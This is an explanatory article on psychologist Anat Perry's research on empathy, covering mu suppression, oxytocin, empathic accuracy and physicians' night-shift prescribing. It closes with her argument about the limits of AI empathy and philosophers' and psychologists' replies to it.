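# Anat Perry: her research on empathy and her views on AI empathy

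## Training and early research on the brain

Anat Perry is a psychologist who studies empathy, or how people understand, share and respond to others' feelings. She runs the Social Cognitive Neuroscience Lab at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and is an associate professor there. She has recently turned to the empathic-sounding language of AI systems, but her research from 2009 to 2018 dealt with the human brain. Much of it tested the idea that people understand others partly by re-enacting, in their own motor system, what they see others do.

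### Education and posts

In her curriculum vitae, Perry (2024) lists three degrees, all from the Hebrew University: a BA in English linguistics and cognitive sciences (2002–2005), an MA in clinical psychology (2006–2008) and a PhD in psychology (2008–2011). Shlomo Bentin supervised her doctorate, as she recounts in a short biography, *Anat Perry, PhD*. She then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Haifa with Simone Shamay-Tsoory (2011–2013) and at the University of California, Berkeley, with Robert Knight (2013–2017).

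Perry joined the Hebrew University's faculty in 2017 as a senior lecturer, equivalent to an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 2022. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Anat Perry*, she was a fellow of the Harvard Radcliffe Institute in 2025–2026 and is now a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, also at Harvard.

Mind & Life (2023), an institute that has funded her work, credits her with founding the Jerusalem lab and lists three questions behind her research: which behavioral and brain mechanisms underlie empathy, how far social and non-social thinking overlap, and what the answers could explain about social difficulties in autism, social anxiety or psychopathy. The question about overlap mattered most for her early experiments, because a brain signal that changes while someone watches another person may reflect only attention.

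### Three components of empathy

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of empathy, which can occur separately. Suppose a woman comes back from a meeting with her manager and tells her coworkers that it went fine. One coworker works out from her clipped voice that the manager humiliated her, but he is unmoved and goes back to his screen. He has shown cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks or feels. A second has no idea what happened, but her misery lowers his own mood, and he leaves the room to escape the feeling. This is affective empathy, or emotional empathy, which is sharing another person's feeling. A third neither guesses the cause nor shares her misery, but he wants her afternoon to go better and takes over her phone calls. This is motivational empathy, or empathic concern, which is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to help.

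Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and the desire to help usually occur together, which is why everyday speech has one word for them. Most of Perry's early experiments examined how people perceive actions or recognize emotions, which relates to cognitive empathy. A study of other people's pain comes closest to affective empathy. The experiments described here did not measure whether participants wanted to help.

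Perry and Shamay-Tsoory wrote a chapter on cognitive and emotional empathy in 2013. Its abstract, in the Perry Lab's *Publications*, starts from two theories of how people understand one another. Theory theory holds that they reason from what they have learned about how minds work, and simulation theory that they use their own thoughts and emotions as a model of someone else's. The chapter drew on evidence from brain scans, electrical recordings and patients with brain damage to connect simulation and more deliberate reasoning about minds to the empathic responses each might produce. By then Perry had spent several years looking for simulation in the brain's electrical activity.

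### Mu suppression as a sign of mirroring

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. What reaches an electrode is the summed activity of a great many cells, so the signal is strong when they fire in step and weak when they do not. Over the sensorimotor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement and registers touch, cells at rest settle into a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). This is the mu rhythm. When a person moves, the cells fall out of step and the power of the rhythm drops. Researchers call the drop mu suppression and commonly express it as a percentage of a baseline:

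suppression = 100 × (power during the task − power during the baseline) ÷ power during the baseline

If power is 10 units at baseline and 7 during the task, the result is −30%.

Watching someone else move can have the same effect. Hobson and Bishop (2017), in *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, trace this observation to Gastaut and Bert, who showed people a film of a boxing match in the 1950s. The rhythm disappeared within seconds of the boxers appearing, although the viewers sat still, and in many of them it returned when the camera turned to the crowd. Decades later, Italian neuroscientists found mirror neurons in the macaque brain, cells that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers can seldom record from single cells in people, but mu suppression, like mirror neurons, responds to both one's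 own movements and other people's, so many adopted it as an inexpensive sign of a human mirror neuron system.

Extending this reasoning to empathy required a further step. If people understand others' feelings by simulating them, and the mirror system does the simulating, then tasks that call for empathy should produce more mu suppression than tasks that do not.

The weak point is that the occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the head, has its own rhythm in the same 8–13 Hz range, called alpha. Alpha weakens when people look attentively or make a mental effort, and changes in it can spread widely across the scalp. If viewers find a hand more interesting than a ball, alpha may drop at the central electrodes too, and the drop will look like mirroring. A dull baseline creates the same false impression. If boredom raises the baseline in the example above from 10 units to 14, the same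 7 units during the task give a result of −50%.

Perry encountered this problem in 2010, when she and Bentin tested whether attending to the intention behind a hand's movement toward an object increases mu suppression. Both the mu and alpha rhythms changed with the difficulty of the task, and neither responded specifically to intention. Perry and Bentin recommended that every report of mu suppression include data from the occipital electrodes as well as the central ones, and Hobson and Bishop quote this recommendation with approval.

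Hobson and Bishop (2016) had also tested the measure directly in *Mu suppression*, the largest mu suppression study up to that point. In it, 61 adults watched videos of a moving hand and of shifting kaleidoscope patterns. When participants moved their own hands, suppression was strong and confined to the central electrodes. When they watched the videos, hands produced more central suppression than kaleidoscopes only if the baseline was a still image from the same trial, and even then 16–21% of participants showed no suppression. Hobson and Bishop concluded that the measure can pick up human mirror activity but that the effect is "weak and unreliable and easily confounded with alpha suppression".

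Fox and colleagues had been more favorable in a meta-analysis of 85 studies, judging mu suppression a valid measure, though they too complained that few researchers reported on electrodes away from the center. Studies that combine EEG with brain scanning give some support to both sides. Several found that mu suppression goes along with activity in supposed mirror regions. But *Amplitude of Sensorimotor Mu Rhythm Is Correlated with BOLD from Multiple Brain Regions* found that mu power also falls as activity rises in areas that control attention.

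### EEG studies of hands, pain and play

Perry and Bentin's 2009 study was about actions alone. They borrowed its design from an earlier experiment with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants watched a left or right hand reach for and grasp objects. For comparison, they saw a moving ball, still pictures of a hand grasping, and objects on their own.

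The EEG results summarized by the Perry Lab matched the earlier scans. Suppression was larger in the hemisphere opposite the moving hand, and when the hand grasped different objects in different ways rather than repeating one movement. Still pictures of grasping also produced suppression, but still objects did not. The difference between hemispheres is the best evidence here for a motor source, since a general rise in alertness would not obviously favor one hemisphere. But varied grasps are more interesting than repeated ones, so attention could also explain why they produced more suppression. Watching a hand pick up an object also gives the viewer no feeling to understand or share.

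In *"Feeling" the pain of those who are different from us*, Perry, Bentin and colleagues (2010) showed participants pictures of a needle pricking a hand or a cotton swab touching it. They told them that some of the hands belonged to a patient who responded as the participants themselves would, and others to a patient with a neurological disease that reversed the usual sensations, so that swabs hurt and needles did not. To respond to the second patient's pain, participants had to set aside how the needle or swab would feel on their own hand.

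They seem to have managed it. In Hobson and Bishop's 2017 account, the 28 participants showed significant suppression to painful pictures, including those of a swab on the patient's hand. This suggests that the response depends on what the viewer believes about the other person and not just on the sight of a needle. The source of the response is less clear. Suppression was strongest over the occipital cortex, but Perry and her coauthors argued that the difference between painful and non-painful pictures came from central and frontal sites. The statistical test for this, an interaction between pain and electrode site, was not significant.

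Hobson and Bishop's second objection is that the researchers used a five-way analysis of variance, which tests many effects at once. With 29 effects and the usual 5% threshold for each, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%, unless the researchers have said in advance which effect they expect. This objection is weaker for the simple difference between painful and painless pictures, which was easy to predict, than for the finer claims about where on the scalp the difference arose. The sample was also small. Hobson and Bishop estimate that even a two-by-two design needs about 47 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction reliably.

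In another 2010 study, Perry, Troje and Bentin controlled better for what viewers saw. They used point-light displays, which reduce a walking person to a few moving dots but still let observers make out a good deal from the motion. Participants saw identical displays throughout and judged the figure's intention (which way it was walking), its emotion or its gender. Because the displays never changed, any difference between conditions had to come from what participants were trying to find out.

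All three tasks reduced power in the mu/alpha band more than a display of non-biological motion did. Judging intention reduced it most, while judging emotion and judging gender did not differ, which fits poorly with the idea that mu suppression tracks emotional understanding. Participants with higher scores on the Empathy Quotient, a self-report questionnaire, showed less suppression in the intention task, although simulation theory predicts more. More empathic people may have found the task easier and needed less effort, but the study could not establish that.

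Perry and her coauthors reported that suppression for intention and emotion was larger at occipital than at central sites, and they concluded that something besides the motor system was involved. Participants also took longer to make the social judgments than to judge the direction of a rolling figure, so the tasks differed in difficulty. Hobson and Bishop single out the paper as a notable exception in a field that often ignored such confounds.

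Other groups also got mixed results when they looked for a correlation between individual empathy scores and mu suppression. Some found small or moderate correlations, and several found none. Perry's lab later linked greater suppression to greater empathic accuracy, which it measured by testing how well people track another person's feelings instead of giving them a questionnaire about themselves.

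In 2011 Perry, Stein and Bentin extended the research from watching actions to taking part in a game. Participants saw hand gestures from Rock–Scissors–Paper, first without any mention of a game, then as moves in one. In other blocks they played the game, either in imagination or for real. They also made the same gestures outside the game. The baseline was a rolling ball.

Mu suppression was larger when people were engaged in the game than when they passively watched the gestures or made them outside the game. This held both while they played and while they viewed the opponent's move. For people who were not playing, knowing that the gestures belonged to a game made no difference. Occipital alpha suppression exceeded mu suppression in every viewing segment, so attention again accounts for a good part of the suppression during viewing. During play, mu suppression was the stronger of the two.

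That reversal makes the playing condition the most convincing evidence in this group of studies that social context affects the motor system itself. Making the gestures outside the game controls for movement, but not for the effort of choosing a move or the wish to win. Engagement with an opponent also differs from empathy, because a good player wants to know what the other person will do next but may have no interest in how that person feels.

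### A hormone, brain damage and implanted electrodes

At Haifa, Perry studied oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding in many vertebrates. Early reports that it made people more trusting had given it a reputation for making people friendlier in general. Perry, Mankuta and Shamay-Tsoory suspected that it makes social cues more noticeable, which might draw some people closer and put others off. They tested this using interpersonal distance, the space people like to keep between themselves and others. According to the Perry Lab's abstract of their 2015 paper, oxytocin led highly empathic people to choose closer distances and less empathic people to choose greater ones.

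That statement is based on a small study, described in Simply Psychology's *Perry et al. 2015 (Personal Space)*. Fifty-four male students took a nasal spray in two sessions a week apart, oxytocin in one and a placebo in the other, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The analysis compared 20 men who scored high on an empathy questionnaire with 20 who scored low. In one task, participants watched a figure approach on a screen and stopped it where they felt comfortable. In the other, they chose between pictures of rooms for a conversation they expected to have later about personal matters.

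| Measure | Group | Placebo | Oxytocin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (% of maximum) | High empathy | 26.11 | 23.29 |
| Stopping distance (% of maximum) | Low empathy | 26.98 | 30.20 |
| Gap between chairs (cm) | High empathy | 80.58 | 78.07 |
| Gap between chairs (cm) | Low empathy | 78.33 | 80.14 |

The opposing pattern was statistically significant for the chairs but absent for the distance between a table and a plant, which suggests that it concerned people rather than space in general. In the stopping task, the pattern was not significant (p = .09), and the high scorers' response to oxytocin was strongest for a rolling ball, which is unexpected for an effect on social cues. A later study by Cohen, Perry and colleagues, *The role of oxytocin in modulating interpersonal space* (2017), linked oxytocin to an overall preference for more distance.

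Because the researchers gave each man both sprays, they could attribute a difference between sessions to the drug, which is a clear advantage over EEG. However, the drug changed where participants wanted others to stand, and the researchers used empathy scores from a questionnaire only to sort participants into groups. The results therefore cannot show that oxytocin makes anyone understand, share or care about another person's feelings.

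At Berkeley, Perry returned to mirroring by studying patients with brain damage. EEG in healthy people cannot show whether the motor response helps them understand others or merely accompanies understanding. Studying patients allows a stricter test. *Effects of prefrontal cortex damage on emotion understanding* (2017) is based on the reasoning that if mirror regions matter for recognizing actions and emotions, people with damage there should be worse at it.

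Perry and colleagues found such deficits after damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a region low in the frontal lobe that researchers usually count as part of the human mirror system. They also found these deficits after damage higher up, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, along with less mu suppression over the sensorimotor cortex.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation in healthy volunteers, since it indicates that emotion recognition depends on these frontal areas. It still does not isolate mirroring, because the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also supports attention and working memory. A patient who struggles to concentrate may both misread an expression and show a weaker EEG response. Recognizing an emotion is also part of cognitive empathy, so a patient could fail at it and still be moved by a friend's distress.

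Perry's most precise recordings came from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place grids of electrodes directly on the surface of a patient's brain for several days to find where seizures begin. Perry, Stiso and colleagues studied seven such patients in *Mirroring in the Human Brain* (2018). Each watched a two-second clip of a hand grasping a cup, a bottle or a pencil, waited a little over two seconds, and then copied the action with real objects. They looked mainly at high gamma activity (70 to 150 Hz), which reflects the firing of cells directly beneath an electrode and so largely avoids interference from a rhythm spreading from elsewhere on the head.

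Perry and colleagues found sites that were active during both watching and grasping in all four regions they examined: parietal, inferior frontal, motor and somatosensory cortex. Neighboring sites responded only to grasping, and a few responded only to watching. They suggest that people can mirror an action without copying it or mistaking it for their own because the overall pattern of activity differs between watching and grasping, even where some of the cells are the same.

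Some mirror sites fell silent during the wait, while others stayed active throughout. The researchers thought this continued activity might reflect rehearsing the movement or simply holding it in memory. In the motor cortex, 19 of 25 mirror sites fell silent. Sites that stayed active were more common in the right hemisphere (24 of 46) than in the left (5 of 29). Patients with right-hemisphere grids had to watch and use the left hand, which is usually clumsier and may have required more rehearsal.

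In the recordings, mu suppression appeared at sites where high gamma activity rose, and it was most prominent over sensorimotor regions. The mu suppression measured in the older EEG work therefore has a counterpart in the cortex during action and observation, even if a scalp electrode has trouble separating mu from alpha.

The study had only seven patients, and their doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons. Each electrode records from many cells, so a site that responds to both watching and grasping may not contain any single neuron that responds to both. Checks with three more patients suggested that most of the sites responded specifically to biological motion, and that they were active even when the patient had not been told to imitate. The task is a larger limitation for understanding empathy, because the patients watched clips of hands picking up objects, which showed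 no emotion to recognize or share.

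## Studies of empathy at her Hebrew University lab

In Jerusalem, Perry studied empathy using people's true stories about their own lives instead of the moving hands and dots from her earlier studies. Her lab's main measure became empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's estimate of a person's feelings matches that person's own report.

### The empathic accuracy task

A volunteer, called the target, spends two or three minutes on camera telling an emotional story from their life. The target then watches the recording and moves a slider between 0 (very negative) and 100 (very positive) to show how they felt at each moment of the telling. Later, an observer watches the recording and uses the same kind of slider to show how they think the target felt. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two series of ratings, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion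 and 0 if they are unrelated.

Genzer, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Mu rhythm suppression over sensorimotor regions is associated with greater empathic accuracy*, averaged the ratings over three-second windows. Here is an invented example with five windows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Observer | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

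Subtracting each person's mean leaves 10, 0, −20, −10 and 20 for the target and 10, 0, −10, −20 and 20 for the observer. Multiplied pair by pair and added up, these come to 900. Each person's squared differences add up to 1,000, so:

r = 900 ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.90

This observer followed the story well but thought the target felt worse than she did, rating her 10 points too low on average. The correlation does not measure that error, and would still be 0.90 if every rating had been another 10 points lower. Genzer and her coauthors also scored change detection, which is whether the observer's rating moved in the same direction as the target's from one window to the next. This observer got three of four changes right, missing the target's recovery in the fourth window.

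The task measures cognitive empathy, and someone can do well at it without sharing the target's feelings or caring about them. A swindler, for example, benefits from reading people accurately. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* that the word "empathic" in the measure's name may have led people to overestimate its connection with kindness.

In 2020, Rum and Perry reviewed 34 studies of empathic accuracy, mostly of people with clinical conditions or related traits. According to the Perry Lab's abstract, people with schizophrenia or autism were less accurate, and there were too few studies of other conditions to judge. They also urged researchers to study people with these conditions as targets, not just as observers.

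### Words, faces and the motor system

Observers can draw on a target's words, tone of voice and face. Zaki (2009) had examined how much each contributes. Jospe, Genzer and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony*, added a measure of the body's response. They recorded stories from 28 targets and presented them to 72 observers, some as video with sound, some as silent video and some as sound alone. They measured heart rate in observers and in targets watching their own recordings, and took synchrony between the two as a sign of affective empathy.

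Observers were more accurate when they could hear the target, and adding the picture to the sound did not help. But observers' and targets' heart rates synchronized more when observers had only the silent picture. This suggests that people understand a feeling mainly through what they hear and share it more through what they see. The sound carried both words and tone of voice, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Because targets and observers watched the same recording, some of the synchrony may come from similar reactions to the footage.

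If words matter this much, damage to the left hemisphere, which handles most language, should reduce accuracy. Earlier research had mostly linked poor emotional understanding after a stroke to the right hemisphere, but it relied on simple cues such as facial expressions. In *Impaired empathic accuracy following damage to the left hemisphere* (2022), Jospe, Genzer and colleagues tested 11 stroke patients with left-hemisphere damage, 13 with right-hemisphere damage and 15 healthy people of similar age.

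The right-hemisphere patients had a visual attention bias, but the left-hemisphere patients were less accurate, especially with sound alone. The groups were small, and patients who cannot follow a story will misjudge the teller's feelings whatever their own capacity for empathy. Still, the result suggests that understanding someone's feelings in everyday life depends heavily on understanding what they say.

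Genzer and her coauthors used the same three formats to study mu suppression, the drop in the brain's sensorimotor rhythm that Perry had studied since 2009. Twenty Berkeley students watched nine videos during EEG recording and rated them on a second viewing, because moving a slider would itself suppress the rhythm. Greater suppression over the right sensorimotor cortex was associated with greater accuracy (p = .04), regardless of format. Suppression over the occipital cortex did not predict accuracy, which suggests that visual attention alone does not explain the result.

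A second experiment, with 46 students in Jerusalem and videos in Hebrew, did not replicate this result in the usual 8–13 Hz band. When the researchers then tried a narrower band around each person's own peak frequency, the link was stronger for silent videos than for the other formats, but within the silent videos it fell just short of significance (p = .053).

That result lost significance when the researchers restored the outlying trials they had removed. The first experiment's result also lost significance when they removed outliers or used the narrower band. The researchers had predicted that the link would be strongest for silent videos, and they suggest that observers rely on motor simulation mainly when they have no story to reason from. This explanation fits the 2020 study, but the researchers turned to the narrower band only after the usual one had shown no link. *Feedback matters*,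 an independent EEG study, found no significant correlation between mu suppression and empathic accuracy after correcting for multiple tests.

The first experiment's result is also the opposite of what Perry, Troje and Bentin found in 2010, when people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed less suppression while judging which way a dot figure was walking. One possible reason is that the questionnaire measured how empathic people believed they were, while the later task tested their empathy. Judging the dots may also have been easy for more empathic people, whereas following a two-minute story takes sustained attention, and observers whose minds wander may show less suppression and be less accurate. The 2010 task also produced strong occipital suppression, so its result may have reflected attention more than motor simulation.

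Other groups have linked stronger mu suppression to both higher and lower scores on empathy questionnaires. In *Gender Differences in the Mu Rhythm of the Human Mirror-Neuron System*, people who reported more distress at others' suffering showed more suppression when they watched hands move. In one condition of *Feedback matters*, people with lower self-rated cognitive empathy showed more suppression, as in 2010. Because the direction of the link changes with the questionnaire and the task, mu suppression cannot measure how empathic someone is.

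### Errors in judging the strength of feelings

The observer in the invented example had a high correlation but overestimated how bad the target felt. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in seven studies with 2,463 participants, reported in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*. They subtracted the emotional intensity that targets reported from the intensity that observers perceived, so a positive result means overestimation.

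Observers generally overestimated the intensity of other people's emotions, especially negative ones such as sadness and anger. The researchers report the size of this bias in standard deviations, as Cohen's d (by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Among 201 Americans who read short accounts of real events, d was 0.52 for negative emotions, with no significant bias for positive ones. Among about 1,200 Israelis who watched videos, d was 0.93 for all emotions together. Strangers talking over Zoom also overestimated emotions (d = 0.54), whether or not they could see each other, and listeners in a similar study still did so one to three days later (d = 0.77).

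The bias was smaller between romantic partners. In 100 couples with a new baby, the effect size was d = 0.22 for negative emotions, and in another 80 couples the bias was not significant. In a separate survey, 403 people in the UK considered themselves fairly accurate judges of others' feelings but believed that others underestimated theirs.

The researchers tested whether people give high numbers when they rate any emotional story. In one study, listeners rated their own reactions instead of the storyteller's feelings, and their ratings were no higher than the storyteller's. But listeners would normally feel less than the person the events happened to, so these ratings could still reflect a habit of giving high numbers. Storytellers may also play down their feelings, in which case listeners would be more accurate than their scores suggest. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain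 a bias that appears in so many settings, but their design cannot rule it out. They also analyzed existing data without registering their plan in advance.

Overestimation may have benefits. Listeners who overestimated a stranger's emotions more also reported more concern and distress when they recalled the story days later. But they rated the stranger's emotions and their own in the same follow-up, so their mood that day could have raised both. In couples, people rated their partners as most responsive when the partner slightly overestimated their negative emotions, and as less responsive when the partner was far off in either direction. The difference between overestimating and underestimating was tiny (d = 0.08), and it does not show whether the bias or the good relationship came first.

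Some people judge others' feelings more accurately than others do, and intellectual humility may be one reason. Michal Lehmann, who led the lab's research on intellectual humility, described it to PsyPost as the understanding "that we don't know everything and that our knowledge is limited" (*intellectually humble people show heightened empathic accuracy and emotional resilience*). Lehmann, Genzer and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 533 participants, published as *Intellectual Humility Predicts Empathic Accuracy and Empathic Resilience* (online 2025, in print 2026).

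In the first study (212 people), humbler participants were more accurate, especially about members of an outgroup. Humility and accuracy were linked again in the second study (112). In the third (209), the researchers used an exercise to make people feel humbler, and those who felt humbler were more accurate. The researchers randomly assigned the exercise, but not how humble people felt afterward, so the link between humility and accuracy is still a correlation.

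In 2021, Israelashvili and Perry tested feedback as a more direct remedy for misreading others. In two experiments with 398 people, some observers learned what a person had actually felt during several videos, while others rated the same videos without feedback. According to the Perry Lab's abstract, the observers who received feedback then judged the same person's feelings more accurately. People may therefore misread others partly because they seldom find out when they are wrong.

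### Painkillers on the night shift

An emergency doctor's view of a patient's pain can affect whether the patient goes home with a painkiller. Perry was one of two senior researchers on *Physicians prescribe fewer analgesics during night shifts than day shifts* (Choshen-Hillel, Sadras et al., 2022), which combined laboratory tests with hospital records.

The laboratory part involved 67 resident physicians at Hadassah Medical Center in Jerusalem, all tested in the morning. Thirty-six were near the end of a 26-hour shift and had slept about three hours. The other 31 were starting work after about six hours' sleep. The night-shift group showed lower affective empathy, reporting weaker emotional reactions to pictures of hands and feet in painful situations (6.01 against 6.84, d = 0.55). They did about as well as the other group (0.75 against 0.77) on the empathic accuracy task, which measures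 the ability to follow someone's feelings.

The residents also assessed two written cases. One was a woman with a headache and a pain score of 9 out of 10. The night-shift group rated her pain at 70 out of 100, and the rested group rated it at 81. For a man with backache and a score of 8, the ratings were 74 and 78, which is not a significant difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in how likely they were to prescribe painkillers in either case.

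Even the rested doctors rated the headache lower than the woman did, whereas strangers in the directional bias studies usually overestimated negative feelings. Doctors see a great deal of pain and may discount what patients report, so patients may benefit little from the general tendency to overestimate negative feelings.

For the second part, the researchers analyzed 13,482 discharge notes for emergency patients who had come in with pain.

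| Records | Notes | Painkiller prescribed, night | Painkiller prescribed, day | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadassah, first set | 5,000 | 39% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Hadassah, second set | 4,157 | 34% | 43% | 0.69 |
| University of Missouri | 4,325 | 24% | 28% | 0.82 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a prescription at night divided by the odds during the day. In the first set, the night odds were about 39 to 61 and the day odds about 50 to 50, so the ratio was roughly 0.65. Patients in that set reported almost the same pain at night as during the day (6.68 and 6.72 out of 10).

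When the researchers adjusted for reported pain, age, sex, type of complaint, department and other factors, the ratio in the first set rose to 0.79. So differences between night and day patients, doctors and departments explain a good part of the raw gap, but a substantial gap remains.

The gap in prescribing appeared in three sets of records from two countries, which is strong evidence that it exists, but the evidence that reduced empathy causes it is much weaker. Nobody measured the empathy of the doctors in the records, and the residents in the laboratory showed lower empathy without a significant drop in their willingness to prescribe. Night work also combines lost sleep, stress, fatigue and a disturbed body clock, and the researchers could not separate their effects. Senior doctors at Hadassah worked mostly by day, so the comparison between day and night shifts is partly between different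 doctors. The notes also leave out drugs that patients received before discharge.

Choshen-Hillel and colleagues' best argument that reduced empathy explains the gap is that prescriptions for other drugs hardly changed (22% at night and 23% by day), which suggests that the doctors were not just too tired to prescribe. But all these patients had come in because of pain. Renewing a blood pressure tablet probably takes less judgment than deciding whether someone needs an opioid, so general fatigue could affect the opioid decision more. The researchers conclude only that the gap "may arise in part" from reduced empathy. The Hebrew University's *New Study Finds Doctors Prescribe Fewer Painkillers During Nightshifts* (2022) was less cautious and attributed the gap to reduced empathy in its subheading.

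Other research on shifts and empathy has had mixed results. In *The Effect of 12 Hour Shifts, Time of Day, and Sleepiness*, medical students who were sleepier after a shift had lower emotional empathy. But *A night on call or an overnight shift*, a survey of 229 Japanese resident physicians, found no difference between empathy scores before and after a night's work. Its randomized design is stronger than a comparison of two existing groups, but its questionnaire covers doctors' general approach to patients and could miss a drop in empathy that lasts one morning.

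### One person's pain and a group's

In *Empathy for the pain of others*, which Perry listed as in press in early 2024, Gordon, Yaniv, Perry and Choshen-Hillel reported that people are sensitive to an individual's pain but not to a group's. An administrator who decides how many doctors should work a night shift affects hundreds of patients without meeting them, and may get less guidance from empathy than a doctor who sees patients one at a time. Perry and Choshen-Hillel have an Israel Science Foundation grant, titled "Empathy for Many", to study organizational decisions.

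The lab's work gives good evidence that human empathy is error-prone, and some evidence that people feel it only for certain others and at certain times. The idea that empathy takes effort, and so fails when people are worn out, is based mainly on the research with tired residents. Weiblen, Perry and colleagues (2021) expected mild anger to reduce empathy too, but did not find this in three experiments with 140 participants in all. Perry and Choshen-Hillel are now studying sleep loss itself with the sleep researcher Matthew Walker, in a project called "Tired of caring" that runs until 2027.

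## Her argument about AI empathy and the replies to it

Perry has argued since 2023 that a chatbot's empathy lacks what people value most in empathy from one another, even though a chatbot does not tire. In her research, night-shift doctors showed less affective empathy than rested ones. According to *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a report in The Justice, Brandeis University's student newspaper, her interest in AI empathy began when she discovered Koko, a mental health app that had tried out AI-written replies.

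### The artificial-empathy paradox

Perry made her argument in a short article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, "AI will never convey the essence of human empathy" (2023). It starts from what she calls the artificial-empathy paradox: people receive AI empathy well until they learn that it came from AI. This is puzzling only if the value of empathy lies entirely in the words. Perry thinks much of it lies in what the words reveal about whoever wrote them. As Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote and summarize it, her explanation has four premises:

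1. AI can learn to say the right words.
2. Recipients who know that AI produced the words cannot feel that anyone shares their pain or joy.
3. Human empathy takes effort and people have a limited amount of it, so giving it to someone shows that this person matters.
4. AI empathy costs no time or emotion, so it shows nothing of the kind.

Few people now dispute that AI can word an empathetic reply well. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton gives a mundane explanation. A language model learns from a huge number of people's attempts to comfort one another, and combining them smooths out individual clumsiness, much as the average of many guesses at a cow's weight is more accurate than most single guesses. This process doesn't require the system to feel anything.

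Perry's article, with its title, makes three claims: AI has no empathy, people value AI empathy less, and this will never change. The first is about the system. The second is about recipients, and researchers can test it by changing what they tell people about a message's source, as Perry later did in nine experiments. Because participants respond to what they believe, the results cannot show whether the system feels anything. The third is a prediction about future people and machines, which no experiment on present ones can establish. The four premises mainly support the second claim.

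In an interview for Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), Perry granted that chatbots can express cognitive and motivational empathy but denied that they can offer affective empathy, which she thinks comes from real-life experience. She said that a chatbot claiming to share someone's pain is "just faking it".

This division into three components is the clearest link to her earlier research. The Perry Lab describes its AI research as a study of the gap between humans and AI in each one. Perry used the same division in the abstracts of two talks called *The Artificial-Empathy Paradox*, one in 2025 and one in February 2026. Her experiments on mirroring mostly measured responses to moving hands. They therefore give only weak grounds for inferring a further reason to doubt AI empathy, which is that a system with no body or feelings has nothing with which to simulate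 another person's feelings. The link between her research on tired doctors and the premise about effort is also an inference, though a more natural one.

### Whether attitudes could change

Alexander Tagesson and Jakob Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University in Sweden, concede to Perry that AI may never share feelings, and that people who learn that a chatbot wrote a comforting message will probably not take its empathy as genuine. But they argue that recipients' attitudes are not a reason to dismiss artificial empathy in general.

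They argue that a mother's empathy has value for her child whether or not the child believes in it, and that therapy does not lose its value because some people distrust psychologists. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI empathy is worthless, since a sensible message may calm a frightened person whatever they think of its author. But it does not refute the premise about shared feeling. A child who doubts her mother still gets fed and protected, because the mother does care and acts on it. The child misses the comfort of feeling cared for, which is what Perry's argument is about.

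Their point that attitudes change is a stronger objection, because it challenges the word "never" in Perry's claim. They cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), who told some participants that an AI system had a caring motive, others that its motive was manipulative, and others that it had no particular motive. Participants who expected a caring system perceived it as more empathic, and the effect was stronger with more sophisticated AI. People's reactions to AI can therefore change, but the researchers changed them by persuading people that the system cared. This result would be expected under Perry's explanation, in which the value of empathy depends on believing that someone cares.

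People could also change their attitudes for a bad reason, such as taking a chatbot's warmth as a sign that they matter to it. If the chatbot is equally warm to everyone and gives up nothing to be so, they would be mistaken. Tagesson and Stenseke point to the opposite error, in which people are more skeptical about animals' minds than their own standards justify. The comparison with animals helps their case only if AI systems have mental capacities that people could overlook, and Tagesson and Stenseke do not try to show that today's systems have them.

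Tagesson and Stenseke are also not convinced that effort is what makes empathy meaningful. In research by Hasson and colleagues (2022), people who learned to see empathy as unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke think the people who received those hugs would value them no less if they learned that the huggers saw empathy as unlimited. This is plausible, but the finding is about the people who gave the hugs, so how the recipients would react is a guess. Also, someone who thinks empathy is unlimited still spends time on a stranger and risks being rejected.

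Their most interesting proposal is an AI system devoted to one person. That person would matter more to it than anyone else, and it would show them more empathy as the relationship deepened. Some users of companion chatbots already have strong feelings for them. Such a system would partly answer Perry's complaint that AI does not single anyone out. But a company would have set it up to be devoted to whoever opened the account, and could run another copy for the next customer.

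Choice may not be essential, though. Parents don't choose their children, and children still take their parents' love as proof that they matter. But parents also give up a great deal, so the main question is whether devotion without sacrifice would be enough. Tagesson and Stenseke have no direct evidence on this and call for researchers to build and evaluate better systems before drawing conclusions.

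### The case for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. It focuses on how these expressions make people feel and sets aside whether AI can be empathic. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments, it did not avoid empathizing with strangers, tire over time or favor one group over another. It also refused to break rules of fairness for a person it had expressed empathy for. These were informal trials of one chatbot, but the corresponding human failings are well documented, some by Perry's lab.

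They also argue that AI empathy can help people who know it is simulated, just as viewers become absorbed in a television character they know is fictional. People often tell a virtual agent things they would hide from another person, because they worry less about being judged. In one study they cite, people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

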